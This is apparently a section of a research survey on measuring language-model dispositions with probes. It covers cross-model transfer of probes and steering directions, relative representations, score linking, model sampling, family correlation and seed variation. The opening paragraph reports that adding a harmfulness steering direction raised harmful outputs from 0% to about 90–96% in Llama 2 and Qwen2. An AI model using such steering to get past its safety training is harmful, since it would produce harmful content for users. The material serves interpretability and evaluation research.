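*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used linear maps with no constant term to carry steering directions between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It tested 11 concepts, including harmfulness, happiness and sycophancy. Unsteered Llama 2 gave no harmful outputs on the test prompts. Its own harmfulness direction raised the share to 96%, as did the directions carried over from the other two models. In Qwen2, the share was 88% with its own direction and 88%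 to 90% with directions from the other models.

This match is limited evidence that the two models represent a concept similarly, because the researchers fitted the maps to the same texts that defined each concept. A difference of means is a weighted sum of the activations for individual texts, so a map that exactly reproduces the target model's activation for each text must also turn the source model's difference of means into the target's. Least squares can usually achieve an exact fit when there are fewer texts than dimensions, even if the two models represent the concept differently.

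A map between models is better tested on texts other than those it was fitted to. Huang and colleagues report that a map fitted to one concept's texts also worked for other concepts. They used directions from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to steer one with 7 billion. These results suggest that the models share some structure, but the experiments tested steering and didn't produce scores that a survey could compare.

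### The best direction for probing is not the best for steering

It is risky to treat a successful transfer of steering as evidence that a probe will transfer. Sadeghi and Becker examined the difference in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, using the concepts of truthfulness and positive sentiment. Within each model, they compared a range of directions given by

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how much activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives nearly the difference of means, while a smaller λ gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary widely.

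In all six combinations of model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing were. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when all directions had the same limit on how much they could disturb unrelated text.

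The researchers then fitted maps between the models to 12,800 neutral texts and carried both kinds of direction across. Each kind needs its own rule. A steering direction is a displacement, so the map from A to B applies to it directly. A probe turns an activation into a number, so B's activation must first go through the map from B to A. This gives

w_A · (M h_B + b) = (Mᵀ w_A) · h_B + w_A · b

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. The carried probe therefore has weights Mᵀw_A.

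With this rule, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the researchers used the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17%.

The advantage of probes is partly due to the measure, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. If each class's scores follow a normal curve with the same spread, then

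AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ is the gap between the class averages in standard deviations. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a d′ of 2.66. If it loses a third of that gap, its AUROC is still 0.895, which keeps 84% of the above-chance part. Measured by d′, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in only 9 of 12 comparisons. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine comparisons were inconclusive, and all 12 involve the same three models.

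### Relative representations

Instead of translating one model's coordinates into another's, a tester can describe each input by how close it is to a fixed set of anchor inputs. With k anchors a₁, …, a_k, the relative representation of an input x is

r(x) = [θ(h(x), h(a₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(a_k))]

where θ is the angle between two activations:

θ(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Every model's representation then has k numbers, whatever the size of its activations.

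For example, three anchors could be a reckless bet, a soup recipe and a cautious investment. In model A their activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A new input with activation (1.73, 1) is at angles of 30°, 60° and 150° to them. Model B has the same activations rotated by 90° and doubled in length, so the anchors are at (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and the input is at (−2, 3.46). The angles are still 30°, 60° and 150°, so a probe that subtracts the angle to the reckless bet from the angle to the cautious investment gives 120° in both models.

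Using angles does not remove every difference between models. If a third model's activations are A's with (2, 0) added, the three angles become about 15°, 12° and 15°, and the probe's score falls from 120 to 0, even though the inputs are in the same positions relative to one another. Subtracting the anchors' average activation in each model before measuring the angles would fix this.

Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to choose a layer when the best one varies between models. They trained probes on one model and applied them unchanged to others, using 300 or 600 anchors. The trivia probes predicted the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The safety probes predicted whether a separate safety classifier would judge the model's reply unsafe. The maths probes predicted, from the first 128 tokens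 of a solution, whether its final answer would be right.

The table gives AUROC values. "Selected" means the researchers used the probe that worked best on the other source models, without any labels from the target.

| Test | Own ordinary probe | Own anchored probe | Other models' probes, average | Other model's probe, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU trivia, two choices | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
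| TruthfulQA, two choices | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails safety | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat safety | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Transfer was nearly perfect on some tasks and much weaker on others. In the safety task, it was slightly better within named model families, with an average AUROC of 0.849 compared with 0.808 for all other pairs. However, only a few of the 30 pairs were within a family, and dividing the models more broadly into Qwen and non-Qwen made no difference. The model a probe was trained on mattered more. Probes trained on Mistral 7B averaged 0.664 on other models, while those trained on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.876.

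Some transfers failed even though the target's activations contained the information. On maths, a selected probe transferred to GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of only 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. On MMLU, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, but transfer the other way was at chance. Across the trivia tests, transfer was usually worse for target models that answered fewer questions correctly (rank correlation 0.976). Scores for weaker models in a survey could therefore be less reliable.

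### Transferring a ranking without its units

All these results are AUROC values, which depend only on the ranking of inputs within one model. A map or a set of anchors can preserve that ranking perfectly and still leave the zero point and spacing of the scores arbitrary.

A score of zero often has no natural meaning. In Cadile's test on 12 texts, all of Phi-3's scores were between −10 and −24, even for the most empathic texts. In Sadeghi and Becker's formula, the term w_A · b shifts every score equally, so they could ignore it when calculating AUROC, but a survey that compares scores across models can't.

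Including the constant b doesn't fully solve the problem. Least squares chooses b so that B's mapped activations have the same average as A's on the texts used for fitting. A's probe therefore gives both models the same average score on those texts. If B is really more risk-seeking on them, the map removes that difference, much as standardising on shared inputs does.

An inaccurate map also compresses the scores. If it explains 25% of the variance in a probe's scores, the predicted scores have half the original standard deviation. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% on texts about the two concepts. The compression could therefore differ between pairs of models.

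Relative representations can also differ in scale between models. When Bakker and Louizos moved small neural-network probes between models, the average AUROC was only 0.577 on one safety test and 0.629 on the other. Restandardising the angles with each target model's own anchors raised these averages to 0.765 and 0.780. The same change hardly affected linear probes, so a linear probe can have a good AUROC even when the scales differ. The correction may remove real differences between models, because it gives every model the same average on the anchors.

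### Linking scores through shared behaviour

Exam boards have a similar problem when two groups of students take different versions of an exam. They can put some of the same questions in both versions. If the groups do equally well on those questions but average 60 on the first version and 70 on the second, the second is probably about 10 marks easier. The board can then adjust the marks.

For probes, a behavioural test can serve as the shared questions. Suppose models in family A with probe scores of 1 and 3 accept 20% and 60% of gambles. Each point then corresponds to 20 percentage points, so a score of 2.1 corresponds to 42%. In family B, models with scores of 0.4 and 0.9 accept 20% and 40%, so each point corresponds to 40 percentage points and a score of 1.4 corresponds to 60%. A family B model that scores 1.4 is therefore more risk-seeking than a family A model that scores 2.1, even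 though its raw score is lower.

The unit of these converted scores is the share of gambles accepted. The method assumes that the behavioural test measures the same thing in both families and that the relation is roughly linear. Real data are noisy, so a tester would need more than two models per family.

The tester can't then use the same behavioural results to show that the probe works. With two tested models per family, the converted scores would match behaviour perfectly even if the probe had returned random numbers, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points with different scores. To validate the probe, the tester needs models that weren't used in the linking, and preferably a different risk task too.

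If model families differ greatly, a useful probe has to predict the behaviour of new models better than their family averages do. Suppose models in one family accept about 20% of gambles and those in another about 60%. After linking with many models, a useless probe would predict about 20% for every new model in the first family and 60% for every new model in the second. These predictions would correlate strongly with behaviour, but only because the linking step had recorded each family's average.

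This extra testing reduces the number of runs saved by using a probe. If the 200 models came from ten families, and the tester used four models per family for linking and another four for validation, 80 models would need the full behavioural test. At 1,000 runs each, that is 80,000 of the original 200,000 runs. The probe would save no runs in a family of eight or fewer models.

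## Which models to sample and how many independent cases they make

Even when all scores are on the same scale, the share of models that are risk-averse depends on which models the tester counts. In a hypothetical market, developers have released four base models, and others have made 200 fine-tuned versions of them. In each family, one version gets nearly all the use.

| Base model | Base model risk-averse? | Fine-tuned versions | Risk-averse versions | Family's share of use | Most-used version risk-averse? |
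|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 100 | 10 | 5% | No |
| B | Yes | 60 | 20 | 15% | Yes |
| C | No | 30 | 20 | 70% | Yes |
| D | No | 10 | 0 | 10% | No |

The developer of C's most-used version also repeats its training ten times. Each run has a different random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. Six of the ten resulting models are risk-averse.

| Population | Share that is risk-averse |
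|---|---|
| Released base models | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| All fine-tuned versions | 50 of 200, or 25% |
| Models weighted by use | 15% + 70% = 85% |
| Models that this one training process could produce | about 60% |

The figures have different uses. Someone who wants to know what users encounter needs the third, and a developer deciding whether to reuse a training recipe needs the fourth.

Psychologists can usually say whom their results describe, for example the adults of one country. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that sampling language models is hard and defining their population is harder. Federiakin analysed benchmark scores for 3,792 models from one version of a public leaderboard and 1,543 from another, using methods that assume measurement invariance, meaning that trait and score are related in the same way for every model.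 That assumption may be false, because "language model" covers systems with different architectures, training texts and fine-tuning. Federiakin suggests mixture models, which search for subgroups not labelled in advance and allow the relation to differ between them.

A tester can at least state a selection rule that others can apply. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tried to include every decoder-only transformer (the standard design) on the Hugging Face website that had public weights, had 1 to 70 billion parameters and was tuned to follow instructions. This gave them 46 models, and they added 10 proprietary ones. They counted each size as a separate respondent, so a family released in five sizes has five times the influence of a family released in one. They acknowledge that what should count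 as an individual model is an open question.

### What 60 related models are worth

Models resemble one another because fine-tuned versions start from the same base weights, different developers train on much of the same text, and some developers train their models on the outputs of other models. Related models therefore provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

Suppose every family in a sample has m models, and the trait has variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two members of a family. The average of one family then has variance

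(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent models would give σ²/m, so the second factor shows how much the relationship inflates the variance. Dividing the number of models n by this factor gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, 60 models in 6 families of 10 are equivalent to about 11 independent models (60/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10.9). If the share of gambles that models accept has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 for 60 independent models. The 95% confidence interval extends about 16 points either side of the average, because the tester estimates the differences between families from only six families.

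Adding more models from the same six families hardly helps. If the correlation between models in the same family is 0.5, the effective sample size can't exceed 6/0.5 = 12, no matter how many the tester adds. Sixty models, three from each of 20 families, would give an effective sample size of 30.

The formula applies when the six families are a sample from a larger set. If they are the whole population and the tester has measured every member, there is no sampling error, however closely the models are related.

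### Evidence that models resemble one another

Most measurements of similarity between models concern their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Sharing a developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6.

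More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Grouping models by developer could therefore miss closely related models.

Studies of models as judges show a similar pattern. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses panels of models to check product data for online shops, the errors of two judges correlated at 0.53 on average within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. In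 *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions.

These correlations measure whether two models fail on the same questions. They can't serve as ρ in a survey of dispositions, where ρ must measure whether related models have similar overall rates of behaviour. For example, two models could each gamble on 40% of prompts but choose different prompts. A tendency that all language models share also makes a panel of judges less useful, but it doesn't cause sampling error in a survey of language models because it is part of the average being estimated. The tester should instead estimate ρ from behavioural tests, as the share of the variance between models that comes from differences between families. The judge results matter more for labelling, because if language models label which answers are deceptive, extra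 judges will correct few of the labelling errors.

### Family trees and adjustments for ancestry

When developers don't disclose a model's ancestry, its outputs can provide clues. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows a method from genetics, treating prompts as genes and the tokens a model generates as gene variants. The resulting trees correctly grouped open models into known families. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a tree from differences in how models respond and generally recovers known lines of descent, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. Similar outputs may also come from shared training data, so a close match doesn't prove descent. Similarity from either source can reduce a survey's effective sample size.

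Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. One remedy is to give each family its own average in the statistical model. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that this captures only part of the dependence, since some members of a family are more closely related than others. Another remedy is to select a balanced sample, but according to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), this discards most of the data and still doesn't achieve independence. Phylogenetic methods keep all the data and use the family tree to set the expected correlation between each pair of languages.

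The weights for an average that allows for ancestry are

w = C⁻¹1 / (1ᵀC⁻¹1)

where C is the table of correlations between models and 1 is a column of ones. For example, suppose two fine-tuned copies with a correlation of 0.8 each accept 60% of gambles, and an unrelated model accepts 30%. The simple average is 50%. The formula gives each copy a weight of 0.26 and the unrelated model 0.47, so the adjusted average is about 46%. The three models are worth 2.1 independent ones.

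This adjustment suits a tester estimating the typical result of developing a model. It is wrong for estimating what share of existing models gamble, because two copies of a model count as two members of that population. A family tree may also describe models less well than it describes languages, since a model can combine the weights of several others or train on the outputs of an unrelated one.

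### The effect of random seeds and instruction data

Models trained by the same recipe can also differ. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured how much of a model's pattern of cognitive biases comes from its base model, its instruction data and chance. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two datasets, Tulu-2 (conversations between users and assistants) and Flan (a collection of over 1,000 language tasks). They used three seeds for each pairing of base model and dataset, which produced 12 models.

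The tests for 32 biases compared each model's answers to prompts with and without a detail that should make no difference. Scores run from −1 to 1, with positive scores for the bias people usually show and negative scores for its reverse.

The base model affected the models' biases more than the instruction data did. In the framing effect, a choice changes when the same facts are worded differently, such as "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". All six versions of OLMo scored at least 0.32 on this bias, and all six versions of T5 scored at most 0.29. Across all the biases, however, the groups overlapped. On a measure where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so pretraining data may not explain all of the difference between them.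 Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned.

Seeds made a large difference to some biases. The table shows the three versions of OLMo trained on Tulu-2.

| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Preference for certain outcomes | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
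| Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The preference for guaranteed outcomes is similar to risk aversion, and even its sign depends on the seed. Knowledge scores were almost identical, so a capability test would not have revealed the difference.

The standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, was between 0.08 and 0.13 in the four combinations (calculated from the published scores). For OLMo trained on Tulu-2, it was 0.10, almost as large as the average absolute size of a bias (0.11), although Itzhak and colleagues call the variation moderate.

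A single checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) may therefore misrepresent its recipe. A tester who had only the third seed would conclude that this recipe produces a preference for the status quo. The average over the three seeds is −0.23, with a standard error of about 0.25, so even three runs don't establish the direction of the preference. This is not a problem if the population is released models, because the released checkpoint is the one people use.

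Other training processes could produce more or less variation than this experiment did. The seeds affected only fine-tuning, and the researchers used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Repeating pretraining with different seeds might produce larger differences.

### Models that outsiders cannot probe

Outside researchers need a model's weights to probe it, so many of the models in probe studies are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B all date from 2024. Some studies used newer or larger models, including Qwen-3.5-122B to study task preferences and models of up to about 1 trillion parameters to study prompted lies. Leading systems such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are closed, so any outside survey of probe scores will lack them unless their developers run the same probes and report the results.

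Models missing from the sample could make up much of a population weighted by use. Suppose closed models account for 80% of all use, and a perfect survey of open models finds that risk-seeking ones account for 20% of open-model use. Risk-seeking models could then account for anywhere from 4% to 84% of all use.

There is some evidence that open and closed models answer tests differently. Meyer and colleagues gave their 56 models personality questionnaires and tests of risk preference. Some questionnaire items were worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A consistently anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while one that favours high numbers agrees with both. The researchers calculated each respondent's average answer to each kind of item, then the correlation r between the two averages across respondents. The share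 of the variation due to a preference for one end of the scale is

(1 + r)/2

For neuroticism, r was 0.68 among the models and −0.82 among 20,993 people, which means response bias explained 84% of the differences between models and 9% of the differences between people. Across five personality traits, it explained 81% to 90% of the differences between models. The bias was larger on the risk tests than on the personality questionnaires. An index of the bias, which also covered some of the risk tests, averaged 0.48 in open models and 0.23 in proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions, but the gap is a reason not to treat open models as a random sample of all models.

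Testers can still run behavioural tests on closed models through their public interfaces and combine the results with the estimate for open models.

### A sampling plan

The tester should first define the population of models in writing, with a date, a rule for what counts as one model and a rule for weighting the models. "Instruction-tuned models with public weights on 1 October 2026, each size counted once" is specific enough for someone else to compile the same list.

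The tester next divides the list by family and by training stage (base, instruction-tuned or further fine-tuned). The tester then draws models at random within each group, so that small families appear, and weights the results if models in different groups had different chances of selection. For a fixed number of models, adding families is usually better than adding versions from the same families. Where developers have released several models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, the sample should include at least three of them, so that the tester can estimate seed variation separately from differences between recipes.

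Validation should hold out whole model families. If the tester splits the models at random, most test models will have close relatives in the training set, and a probe that only detects family membership can predict their behaviour. With ten families, the tester can use nine to fix every setting, including the layer, the prompts and the mapping from score to behaviour, then predict behaviour in the tenth and repeat this for each family. The tester should check how far the predicted average for the held-out family is from the observed one, and whether the scores rank its members correctly.

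Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole families, since resampling individual models treats related models as independent. Even ten families make a small test. If a useless probe had an even chance of beating a simple baseline in each held-out family, it would have a 5.5% chance of beating the baseline in at least eight of the ten. The survey report should therefore list each family's estimate and interval, along with the number of models that had behavioural tests.
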